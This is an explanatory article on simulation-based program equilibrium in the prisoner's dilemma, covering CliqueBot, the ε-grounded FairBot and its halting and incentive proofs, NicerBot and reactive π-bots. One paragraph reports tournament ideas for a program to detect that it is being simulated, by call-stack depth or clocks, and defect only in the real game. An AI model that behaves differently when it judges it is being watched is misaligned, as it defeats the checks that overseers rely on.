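# Simulation-Based Program Equilibrium and ε-Grounded Cooperation

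## Games played by programs that can read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and outputs an action for its owner. A program equilibrium is a choice of programs, one per player, from which no player can gain by submitting a different program. Game theorists study these games because they allow outcomes that ordinary one-shot play rules out, especially cooperation between strangers. A program can compare another program's text with its own, look for proofs about what the other program will do, or run it. Simulation-based program equilibrium is the study of programs that run the other programs' code.

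### The prisoner's dilemma as a program game

Most of the literature starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, interviews the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, who sets the game up with money. Two strangers each choose between taking 1 dollar for themselves and giving the other player 3 dollars, and each cares only about their own takings. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting, which yields these payoffs (player 1's first):

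| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the common reading of the puzzle as a conflict between individual and group rationality.

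The players now submit programs instead of choosing actions directly, and the ordinary game becomes the base game. If player 1 submits program *p* and player 2 submits program *q*, player 1's action is *p*(*q*), the output of *p* when it receives the code of *q*, and player 2's action is *q*(*p*). The payoffs still come from the base game's table. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the name "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

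The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. If players could submit only these two, the program game would be equivalent to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Only programs whose output depends on the opponent's code can change the result.

Several real situations come close to this model. Tennenholtz had internet software agents in mind, and eBay's bidding proxies were an early and very simple example. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extends the idea to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one software system can read another's source code. It also cites legal contracts as an application. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds smart contracts, which are agreements that execute as code,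 and language models, where the prompts people write serve as the programs. Oesterheld's example in the interview is a charity that publishes the code of the AI system it uses to allocate donations. The model would not apply if the charity kept its code private, and it fits individual people least well because they have no source code for anyone to run.

### CliqueBot and the folk theorem

This literature began with a one-line program that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and Howard (1988) described it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Later authors rediscovered it independently of Howard. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) lists Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book and Tennenholtz's paper among these rediscoveries. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014),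 in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program compares the two texts, finds them equal and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If player 2 switches to any other program, player 1's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so player 2 gets at most 1. Switching would lower a player's payoff by at least 2, so access to source code adds a cooperative equilibrium. CliqueBot also never gets the payoff of 0, because it cooperates only with a program that cooperates back. Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium too, since no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot.

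A program cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a proper part, so to compare anything with its own full text, it must obtain that text some other way. Programmers use a quine, a program built to reconstruct its own source code. According to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, Howard's paper contains a working example in BASIC, which prints "Same Program" when it receives its own text and "Different Program" otherwise. Cooper and colleagues instead assume that every program has access to its own code.

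Cooperation in the dilemma is one instance of a much more general result, which requires two definitions. A list of payoffs, one per player, is feasible if the players can achieve it on average by each choosing actions independently with fixed probabilities. In the dilemma, if player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, player 1 expects 1 − *p* + 3*q* and player 2 expects 1 − *q* + 3*p*. Every pair of payoffs these formulas can produce is feasible.

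A player's minimax payoff is the most that the player can secure when all the others act to hold that player down. In symbols, player *i*'s minimax payoff is

min over *s*₋ᵢ of ( max over *a*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ),

where *s*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' (possibly randomised) strategies, *a*ᵢ for player *i*'s own action and *u*ᵢ for the resulting expected payoff. The others settle on the most damaging strategies they have, and player *i* then makes the best of it. In the dilemma the most damaging thing an opponent can do is defect, the best answer to that is to defect as well, and so the minimax payoff is 1 for both players.

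Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs that program equilibria can produce are exactly the feasible ones that give every player at least their minimax payoff. This holds for any number of players. In the dilemma, these include 3 each, as well as unequal payoffs such as 1.5 and 3.5, which result when player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. They exclude 0 for one player and 4 for the other, because the player with 0 could get 1 by submitting DefectBot. Game theorists call a result of this form a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

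The definition of feasibility requires players to choose independently, so Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover payoffs that they can reach only by coordinating their random choices. Take a game in which two players get 2 and 1 if both choose *a*, 1 and 2 if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. If both could watch the same coin and choose *a* on heads and *b* on tails, each would average 1.5. With separate coins they would sometimes mismatch, and no pair of independent strategies gives 1.5 each. Cooper and colleagues call payoffs like these feasible with correlation. The difference does not show up in the prisoner's dilemma, because there a player's average payoff depends only on how often each side cooperates.

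### What one extra space does

Tennenholtz's equilibria all rest on comparing texts, and so they share CliqueBot's main weakness. Imagine that two programmers have the same idea and write it down separately:

```
Version A:  if opponent == this_program: cooperate
            else: defect

Version B:  if opponent != this_program: defect
            else: cooperate
```

Version A receives the text of version B, finds that it differs from its own, and defects. Version B does the same, so both players get 1, although each submitted a program designed to cooperate. Oesterheld gives this example in the interview with Filan and adds that a single extra space would have the same effect. Howard noticed this problem with spaces in 1988. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

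Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on exactly the same program text, character for character, but this is difficult for people who write long programs for many purposes, perhaps years apart. A programmer could also give CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to decide which programs belong on it before the game starts, and CliqueBot would defect against any program not listed.

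Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the programs have no general way to compare what their texts mean instead of how they are written. Filan adds that even a perfect test of equivalence would correctly class versions A and B as different programs, because they behave differently. When the opponent is version A, version A cooperates and version B defects.

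Researchers say they want "robust" equilibria, but Oesterheld concedes that nobody in this literature has formalized robustness as a solution concept like Nash equilibrium. Intuitively, a robust equilibrium should survive changes to a program's code that don't affect its behavior. In practice, this idea has led researchers towards programs that respond to what the opponent does rather than to how its code is written.

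### Running the opponent

A program has an obvious way to find out what its opponent does, which is to run the opponent's code against itself and copy the result:

```
return opponent(this_program)
```

Against CooperateBot this copying program cooperates, and against DefectBot it defects. Spaces and reordered clauses in either opponent's code make no difference to it. It also gives opponents the right incentive, because a program that cooperates with it earns 3 and a program that defects against it earns 1. (CliqueBot still defects against it, as CliqueBot does against everything that is not CliqueBot, and the copying program then defects too.)

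The trouble starts when both players submit it. Call the two programs A and B.

1. To choose its action, A needs to know what B does against A, so A starts a run of B.
2. This simulated B needs to know what A does against B, so it starts a run of A.
3. The new A starts another run of B, which starts another run of A, and so on.

Each run waits for an answer from the run it started, and no run ever returns one. Each program would be copying the other correctly if both cooperated or if both defected, but the calculation never reaches either outcome.

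The payoffs to such a pair depend on the rules for programs that fail to halt. Tennenholtz avoided the issue by using a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld allows a default action, such as defection, to replace the missing output. If the default is defection, the two copying programs would earn 1 each and would not be in equilibrium, because a player who switched to CooperateBot would be copied and earn 3. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs do not halt against one another.

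A deterministic program can't enforce a fixed depth limit on its own, such as simulating ten levels down and then cooperating. The copy of A at the tenth level has the same code and receives the same input as the A at the top, so it does the same thing. A therefore starts a simulation at every level or at none. The programs could pass a counter from level to level, but both programmers would have to adopt the same convention for it, which brings back the need to agree on details in advance.

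Barasz and colleagues instead wrote a program that cooperates if it can find a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Cooper and colleagues object that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, whereas running it is easy.

### Randomness as a list of numbers

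A program that simulates its opponent can avoid an endless chain of simulations if something, such as a random number, varies from one level to the next. But if a program flips coins while it runs, running it twice can give two different answers, so a simulation may not have a single well-defined result. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem by outputting probabilities, from which the action is then drawn.

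Work on simulation uses another convention, in which the program is deterministic and receives an endless list of random numbers as an additional input. In the version that Cooper and colleagues use, the entries *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To act with probability ε (a small positive number), a program checks whether *r*₀ is less than ε. Oesterheld's version uses a list of zeros and ones, so a program can act with probability 1/8 by checking whether the first three entries are all zero.

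Whoever runs a program now has to supply its list. A simulating program can give its opponent fresh numbers, its own numbers, or its own numbers with the first few removed. The same code with the same opponents and list always produces the same action, but a different list can produce a different action. Cooper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of program game by whether the programs share a list. In a correlated program game, every program receives a shared list and a private one. In an uncorrelated program game, the programs have only private lists.

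When a program's inputs are random, whether it halts can also depend on chance. Suppose a program reads through its list of random numbers until it finds one below ε. On some lists it would search forever, but the probability that the first *k* numbers are all at least ε is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as *k* grows. The program therefore halts with probability 1, or "almost surely". Theorems about simulating programs guarantee halting in this sense.

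### Repeated games, tit for tat and grim trigger

Copying the opponent is an old idea in repeated games, where the same players play a base game in rounds and all see what happened in earlier rounds. If the players know which round is the last, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma breaks down. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists therefore often assume that the game ends after each round with a fixed probability ε, so the players never know whether they are in the last round. The game then lasts 1/ε rounds on average, which is ten rounds if ε is 0.1.

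The two most relevant strategies for this game are tit for tat and grim trigger. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it requires memory of only one round and resumes cooperation after the opponent does. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects in every later round, so it depends on the whole history of play.

Tit for tat and grim trigger can both sustain cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue. Against tit for tat, a player who defects gains 1 in the current round and loses 3 in the next, when the opponent defects in turn. The next round takes place only with probability 1 − ε, so defecting brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or ε ≤ 2/3. Against grim trigger, a player who defects once may as well keep defecting, and so gains 1 immediately and then loses 2 (the difference between 3 and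 1) in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is (1 − ε)/ε, so the threshold is again 2/3.

The folk theorems for repeated games rely on strategies that threaten punishment, in which the other players hold anyone who deviates down to the minimax payoff. Van der Hoek and colleagues observe that a one-shot game seems to leave no room for such threats, because there is no later round in which to carry them out. A simulation can stand in for the missing round, since it shows a program how the opponent acts before the program chooses its own action. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) builds on this similarity with the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that resembles tit for tat. It cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it.

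## Writing a two-player program that simulates and still halts

The copying program runs its opponent at every level, so against a copy of itself it never gets an answer back. The ε-grounded FairBot adds one line to it, and that line lets a chain of simulations end by chance. Written with its random list as an input, the whole program is:

```
ε-grounded FairBot (opponent, r₀, r₁, r₂, ...):
    if r₀ < ε: return C
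    otherwise: return opponent(this_program, r₁, r₂, r₃, ...)
```

C and D stand for cooperating and defecting. On the first line, the program cooperates with probability ε regardless of the opponent, which is the "grounding" in the name. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code on the second line with the same inputs that code would receive in the real game: the source of the ε-grounded FairBot and an endless list of random numbers. It then returns the resulting action.

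### One run against a copy

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Call player 1's program A and player 2's program B. Player 1's action comes from a run of A, which might go as follows:

1. A reads 0.62 at the front of its list. That is not below 0.05, so A runs B.
2. The simulated B reads 0.31 and runs A.
3. The new A reads 0.88 and runs B.
4. The new B reads 0.02, which is below 0.05, so it returns C without running anything.
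5. The A from step 3 returns C, then the B from step 2 returns C, and finally the A at the top returns C.

This run contained three nested simulations. Player 2's action comes from a separate run of B with its own list, and that run might contain forty nested simulations or none.

Only the number at the front of the list changes from one level to the next, so each level has its own chance of stopping.

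### Why the chain ends, and ends in cooperation

A run reaches an *n*th nested simulation only if the first *n* copies in the chain, including the top one, all read a number of at least ε. This happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the program halts with probability 1.

The same formula gives the average length of the chain. The mean of a count equals the probability that it reaches 1, plus the probability that it reaches 2, and so on, so the mean number of nested simulations is

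(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + ... = (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.05, the mean number of nested simulations is 19. People often quote 1/ε, which is 20 here, because they also count the top-level run.

Every run that halts returns C. A run with no nested simulation returns C by the first line of the program, and a run with nested simulations returns whatever the simulation directly below it returned, so the C at the bottom passes up a chain of any length. Two copies therefore cooperate with probability 1, and ε affects only their computing time. If the grounding action in the first line were D instead, two copies would always defect against each other, even with ε at one in a million.

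### When cooperating is the best response

For a pair of these programs to be a program equilibrium, neither player may gain by submitting something else. Suppose player 1 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and player 2 submits any program that cooperates against it with probability *p*. The bot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which cooperates with probability *p* in the simulation too. The bot's overall probability of cooperating is therefore

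*q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*.

Player 2 expects 1 − *p* + 3*q* in this base game, since cooperating costs a player 1 and the other side's cooperation brings 3. Substituting for *q* gives

1 + 3ε + *p*(2 − 3ε).

Player 2 controls only *p*. If ε is below 2/3, the expression increases with *p*, so player 2's best response is a program that always cooperates against the bot and earns 3. At 2/3, every program earns 3, so cooperating is still a best response. Above 2/3, defecting gives a higher payoff.

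Cooperating always lowers player 2's payoff by 1. It raises that payoff by 3 only if the bot simulates player 2's program, which happens with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise the bot cooperates regardless of what player 2 does. Player 2 should therefore cooperate if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1. Tit for tat has the same condition in the repeated game, where 1 − ε is the probability of another round. In a similar dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, the condition becomes ε ≤ 1 − *c*/*b*, so a designer has less room to choose ε when cooperation creates little surplus.

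The argument doesn't depend on the text of player 2's program. Any program that is certain to cooperate with the bot earns the full 3, however its code is written, so even CooperateBot is a best response. CliqueBot would punish all of these programs except an exact copy of itself.

Player 2 can't gain by submitting a program that loops forever, either. Unless the bot cooperates at its first line, it simulates player 2's program and loops too. Oesterheld's rule then replaces both outputs with the same default action, so the outcome is the same as if the bot had copied that action.

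### Why an opponent cannot behave well only in the simulation

The calculation used *p* for both player 2's real run and the run inside the bot. Player 2 would gain from a program that cooperated in the simulation and defected in the real game. The bot would then cooperate every time, and player 2 would earn 4.

No such program exists, because a program's action depends only on its inputs. In both the real game and the simulation, player 2's program receives the bot's source code and a separate list of independent uniform random numbers. The two lists will differ, so the actions may differ on a particular occasion, but the probability of cooperating is the same.

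For this argument to work, the bot has to remove *r*₀ before it passes on its list. Suppose it passed on the whole list instead. The bot simulates only when *r*₀ is at least ε, so a simulated opponent would always receive a first number of at least ε, while in the real game it would receive a smaller one with probability ε. Player 2 could submit a program that defects when the first number is below ε and cooperates otherwise. The bot's simulations would never produce a defection, and player 2 would average 3 + ε. Two copies of this faulty bot would also fail to halt whenever the first number was at least ε, because each simulation would receive the same number and start another.

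A program can test its opponent against something simpler than itself, but the opponent can exploit the test. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that looks for ways to avoid nested simulation, describes a program that cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This program answers quickly and can't start an endless chain of simulations. But the opponent can read the code it is facing, so it can cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against the testing program. The post gives a short example of an opponent that does this by running whatever it faces on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so the opponent cooperates too. The testing program crashes because it has no code to run, so the opponent defects, earning 4 and leaving the testing program with 0.

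A counter that falls by one at each level has a related problem. In 2013 the forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code, and one participant recommended entries of this kind. An entry of rank 0 is a CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Each higher rank simulates the opponent against the rank below and copies the result. After the contest another participant explained how a program that could read the rank in the code and prove things about its opponents would respond. It would defect against rank 0, since rank 0 cooperates regardless. Rank 1 would therefore defect against it, so it would have no reason to cooperate with rank 1, and the same reasoning applies to every higher rank. Cooperation unravels from rank 0 upward, just as it unravels backward from a known last round in a repeated game. The ε-grounded FairBot has no lowest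 rank, because it simulates the opponent against its own unmodified program.

The guarantee covers only programs that have no information beyond their two inputs, but a program on a real computer may have other clues. Participants in the 2013 tournament discussed whether an entry could detect that another entry was simulating it, since a simulated program sits deeper in the call stack. One suggested measuring the depth by calling functions until the machine hit its recursion limit. An opponent with that information, or with an accurate clock, could cooperate when simulated and defect otherwise. Whoever runs the game would have to hide such clues from the programs.

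### Two programs with different values of ε

The two players can use different values of ε. Suppose player 1's program uses ε₁ and player 2's uses ε₂. The chain of simulations alternates between the two programs, so it continues through any two consecutive levels with probability (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). If either value is positive, this product is below 1, so the probability that the chain is still going approaches zero as the number of levels grows.

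If ε₂ is 0, player 2's program is the plain copying program, which loops forever against a copy of itself. Against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε₁ = 0.05, it halts with probability 1 and cooperates. The chains are about twice as long as before, with a mean of 38 nested simulations in player 1's run and 39 in player 2's, because they can stop only at the levels that run player 1's program, which are every second level.

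Each player's incentive to cooperate depends on the other player's ε, so the upper limit of 2/3 applies to both values. Oesterheld states that the two programs form a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate if ε₁ and ε₂ are each from 0 to 2/3 and at least one is positive. Two programmers can therefore choose different values in this range without communicating and still cooperate.

### Choosing ε

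Two copies earn 3 each for any ε in that range, so the equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one value to another. The choice depends on how much computing time the programs have and how often they will meet opponents that defect. Against DefectBot, *p* is 0, so DefectBot earns 1 + 3ε and the bot earns 1 − ε.

| ε | Mean nested simulations against a copy | Runs that reach 100 nested simulations | DefectBot's payoff | The bot's payoff against DefectBot |
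|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 37% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.6% | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.003% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 3 | practically none | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | practically none | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Raising ε shortens the chains of simulations, but it increases the bot's loss to defectors and weakens the opponent's incentive to cooperate. An opponent that defects earns 2 − 3ε less than it would by cooperating, which is 1.85 when ε is 0.05 and 0.5 when ε is 0.5. An ε of about 0.05 or 0.1 looks sensible for this game if the programs can run a few dozen simulations. Long chains arise only when the opponent also simulates the bot. Against DefectBot, the bot needs at most one simulation because DefectBot returns its answer immediately.

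Average running time matters less if the opponent has a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* includes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent, copies the result, and defects if it has no answer within one second. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, it will sometimes run out of time. Suppose one second is enough for 100 nested simulations. About half of them are runs of the ε-grounded FairBot, and with ε = 0.05 the probability that all fifty continue simulating is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. BudgetBot then defects, and if this happens inside FairBot's own simulation, FairBot copies the defection. Raising ε to 0.1 would lower this probability to about 0.5%.

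In the interview, Filan called the long chains wasteful. Two proof-based programs need only the time it takes to find one proof, but two simulating programs call each other in chains that grow longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld largely agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler could remove most of the waste. If it recognised that both programs were ε-grounded FairBots, it could draw the chain's length directly from a geometric distribution (the number of failures before the first success in independent trials), then start with the action at the bottom and apply each program's response in turn. For this bot the bottom action is always C and each response is to copy, so the compiler could return C without running anything.

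Filan proposed building a similar shortcut into the program, so that it would cooperate immediately with an exact copy of itself and simulate any other opponent. An extra space in the opponent's code would defeat the shortcut, as it defeats CliqueBot, but this would do little harm because the program would then simulate the opponent as usual.

### From a forum comment to a journal article

The program appeared on a forum about five years before it appeared in a journal. In the discussion thread for the LessWrong tournament, whose entries were due on 5 July 2013, one participant posted pseudocode for a "MimicBot", which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise reconstructs its own source code and runs the opponent on it. This is the ε-grounded FairBot under another name. The participant knew the main facts about it, including that it almost surely halts and that cooperating is the best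 response when ε is below 1/2. The formula gives this threshold when a player gains twice as much from the opponent's cooperation as it loses by cooperating. The participant also pointed out that the code contains no instruction to defect, which might help other programs prove that it will cooperate, and asked whether anyone had already written about such a program.

Jessica Taylor later described a similar program, NicerBot, in a comment on a post by Stuart Armstrong. The comment dates from before June 2017, when other researchers were already trying to improve on NicerBot. Oesterheld published the version with ordinary simulation in *Theory and Decision*, online in November 2018 and in print in 2019. The article credits Taylor's comment in a footnote and cites a private conversation with Abram Demski. A later contributor to the tournament thread wrote that, as far as they knew, the MimicBot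 comment predated all of these.

The program itself therefore seems to have first appeared in the 2013 comment. Oesterheld's article gave the program its present name, explained its similarity to tit for tat, and extended the method to other two-player games.

### NicerBot and the search for an agent that loses nothing

NicerBot uses a reflective oracle instead of running its opponent. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when that program also consults the oracle. Its answers can all be consistent because it may answer at random in borderline cases. No ordinary computer could serve as such an oracle, but theorists use it to study agents that reason about each other when run time is ignored. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise queries the oracle about the opponent so that it cooperates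 with the same probability as the opponent does.

There is no chain of simulations here and hence nothing to halt, yet NicerBot still needs its ε. Suppose two NicerBots cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. Consistency requires

*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*q* and *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*.

If ε is positive, the only solution is *p* = *q* = 1, so both programs cooperate with certainty. If ε is 0, the equations require only that *p* = *q*. Both programs might then always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate with the same probability in between, depending on which consistent set of answers the oracle gives. Here ε serves only to single out cooperation from the other consistent outcomes, whereas the ordinary simulating program also needs it to halt.

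As the table shows, DefectBot earns 1 + 3ε against NicerBot, and NicerBot gets 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 it could have secured by defecting. *Cooperative Oracles*, part of a series of forum posts from June 2017, grew out of an attempt to remove that loss. According to a comment beneath the post, the researchers wanted either to find an agent that cooperates with itself whatever reflective oracle it uses and that nobody can exploit in expectation, "even by epsilon", or to prove that none exists.

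An agent that responds only to the probability that its opponent cooperates cannot both lose nothing to DefectBot and guarantee cooperation with its copy. To lose nothing to DefectBot, it must defect with certainty whenever that probability is zero. Two copies that both defect are then responding correctly to each other, so mutual defection is always a consistent outcome, and some oracle could select it. An agent with both properties would have to ask the oracle about more than that probability, such as how its opponent treats other programs.

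The post instead has each player specify a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The sets must satisfy a continuity condition, which implies that whatever the others do, each player has some response that it regards as fair. The post proves that under this condition at least one outcome lies in every player's fair set. The procedure then selects a Pareto optimal outcome from this overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap would make one player better off without making another worse off.

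In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player objects to any outcome in which the other earns more. The outcomes that neither objects to are those in which both cooperate with the same probability, and the only Pareto optimal one among them is for both to cooperate with certainty. Neither player can gain anything at the other's expense. The procedure achieves this by choosing the best consistent outcome for the players. The agent that the researchers first looked for would instead have had to reach cooperation with any reflective oracle, including one that favoured mutual defection.

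## Choosing how the program responds: strategies borrowed from repeated games

The ε-grounded FairBot has two settings that a designer could change. It cooperates when it doesn't simulate, and it copies the opponent when it does. Oesterheld generalises the program by leaving both settings open, so that it can play any two-player game. The result is the two-player ε-grounded π-bot:

```
ε-grounded π-bot (opponent, r₀, r₁, r₂, ...):
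    if r₀ < ε: return starting_action
    otherwise: return π( opponent(this_program, r₂, r₃, r₄, ...), r₁ )
```

The policy π maps each action the opponent might take to a response. Some policies use a random number, *r*₁, to choose the response. The program doesn't pass *r*₁ to the simulated opponent, because an opponent with access to *r*₁ could choose to defect only when π would forgive it. The ε-grounded FairBot is the π-bot that starts with C and uses a policy that copies the opponent's action.

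### How a run matches a repeated game

In a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, a player could play the starting action in round 1 and then, in every later round, apply π to the opponent's previous move. Cooper and colleagues call such a policy myopic, because it ignores everything before that move. If the starting action is C and π copies the opponent's move, the strategy is tit for tat.

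Suppose both players submit π-bots with the same ε, and player 1's run contains two nested simulations:

1. Player 1's program runs player 2's program, which runs player 1's program again. This innermost copy plays its starting action, as player 1 would in round 1.
2. Player 2's program applies its policy to that action, as player 2 would in round 2.
3. Player 1's top-level program applies its policy to the result, as player 1 would in round 3.

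So player 1's real action is what player 1 would do in the last round of a three-round game. In general, a run with *k* nested simulations corresponds to a repeated game of *k* + 1 rounds, and both have probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ.

The expected payoff in the last round equals the average payoff per round. Each round played has the same probability ε of being the last, so the expected last-round payoff is ε times the expected total payoff. Since the expected number of rounds is 1/ε, this is the expected total divided by the expected number of rounds.

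The program game doesn't match the repeated game exactly, because the two players' programs run separately. Suppose ε is 0.1 and player 1's ε-grounded FairBot meets a copying program that starts with D. In the repeated game, the players take turns defecting, so one gets 4 and the other gets 0 in every round. Player 1 averages 1.89 and player 2 averages 2.11. In the program game, the two real runs usually have different lengths, so both programs cooperate about a quarter of the time and both defect about as often. The averages are still 1.89 and 2.11, because average payoffs in this dilemma depend only on how often each player cooperates. In a game where they also depend on which actions are played together, two π-bots can earn different averages than the strategies they come from.

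### What the program inherits from the strategy

Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the underlying strategies. The connection is simplest when only player 1 submits a π-bot and player 2 submits an arbitrary program. Player 2's program has the same probability of taking each action in the bot's simulation as in the real game. If a player in the repeated game draws every move from those probabilities, regardless of what has happened so far, and faces player 1's strategy, then each player's average payoff equals that of the corresponding program, whatever the base game is.

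Every opponent in the program game therefore has a counterpart in the repeated game. If no opponent can average more than a certain payoff against the strategy, no program can earn more than that against the bot. If always taking a certain action is a best response to the strategy, a program that always takes that action is a best response to the bot. Neither result requires ε to be small.

One inherited property is exploitability, which Oesterheld describes in the interview with Filan as how much more the other player can get than the player using the strategy. Tit for tat loses only the first round to an opponent that always defects. In the dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 4, the defector finishes 4 ahead, an average of 4ε per round. DefectBot's lead over the ε-grounded FairBot is also 4ε.

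Oesterheld says the program and the strategy are equally exploitable. This is true in this dilemma, because the opponent that gains most from the strategy can use the same probabilities in every round. In other games the program can be less exploitable, because some of the strategy's opponents rely on changing their moves from round to round, and no program corresponds to them.

### The choices available in the prisoner's dilemma

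With only two actions, a policy comes down to two numbers, the probability *x* of cooperating after C and the probability *y* of cooperating after D. Game theorists call strategies of this form reactive. Suppose the bot starts with C and meets an opponent that cooperates with probability *p*. It then cooperates with probability

*q* = ε + (1 − ε)(*y* + (*x* − *y*)*p*).

Cooperating costs the opponent 1 and raises its expected income from the bot by 3(1 − ε)(*x* − *y*). Always cooperating is therefore a best response when

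3(1 − ε)(*x* − *y*) ≥ 1.

Only the difference between *x* and *y* matters here, so a bot can cooperate too often after a defection or too rarely after cooperation. The table applies the formulas, with ε = 0.1, to several strategies listed in *direct reciprocity*, an online game theory text. All except "always defect" start with C. The third numerical column gives what an opponent gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting.

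| Policy | *x* | *y* | Opponent's gain from cooperating | Exploitability | How often two copies cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 100% |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0% |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 1.48 | 100% |
| Generous reciprocator | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.48 | 80% |
| Suspicious reciprocator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 41% |

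An opponent does best against either of the two reciprocators by always cooperating. Neither reciprocator always cooperates with its own copy, so a pair of copies is not an equilibrium. A reactive bot cooperates with its copy every time only if it starts with C and always answers C with C.

Repeated-game theory doesn't single out one strategy for a designer to borrow. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat and always defecting can both be equilibria when the game is likely to last many rounds. Tit for tat owes its reputation partly to winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournament. Oesterheld knew of many tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma but was unsure how much similar work existed for other games.

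### Choosing the starting action

Two copying programs that start with D always defect against each other. If they instead cooperate with probability *s* when they don't simulate, each cooperates with probability *s* overall, so programs that choose their starting action with a fair coin each cooperate half the time.

Starting with D makes the program impossible to exploit. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the program cooperates with probability (1 − ε)*p*, which is never more than *p*. The opponent therefore never earns more than the program.

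But a pair of these programs is not an equilibrium when ε is below 2/3. Each player gets 1, and a player who switched to CooperateBot would get 3(1 − ε), or 2.7 when ε is 0.1. The D-starting program rewards cooperation almost as strongly as the ε-grounded FairBot does, but it never cooperates first. Starting with C instead exposes a player to exploitation of at most 4ε, which is small compared with the gain from cooperating with copies.

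In the interview, Filan suggests that in other games the designer pick a good equilibrium and have the program play its own part in it, both as the starting action and whenever the simulated opponent plays the other part. The designer must still decide how the program responds when the simulated opponent does something else.

### How much to forgive

In the prisoner's dilemma, one option is to forgive some defections. Suppose the program starts with C, always answers C with C, and answers D with C with probability *g*. This is generous tit for tat as a program. Here *x* is 1 and *y* is *g*, so cooperating remains a best response as long as

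3(1 − ε)(1 − *g*) ≥ 1.

At ε = 0.1 this allows *g* up to about 0.63. Grounding and forgiveness both make the program cooperate with opponents that defect, so a larger ε lowers the maximum *g*. At ε = 0.5, *g* can be at most 1/3.

A designer would benefit from staying far below the limit. At ε = 0.1 and *g* = 0.6, DefectBot earns 2.92 against the program, only 0.08 less than an opponent that always cooperates. The program gets 0.36 against DefectBot, compared with 0.90 if it never forgave.

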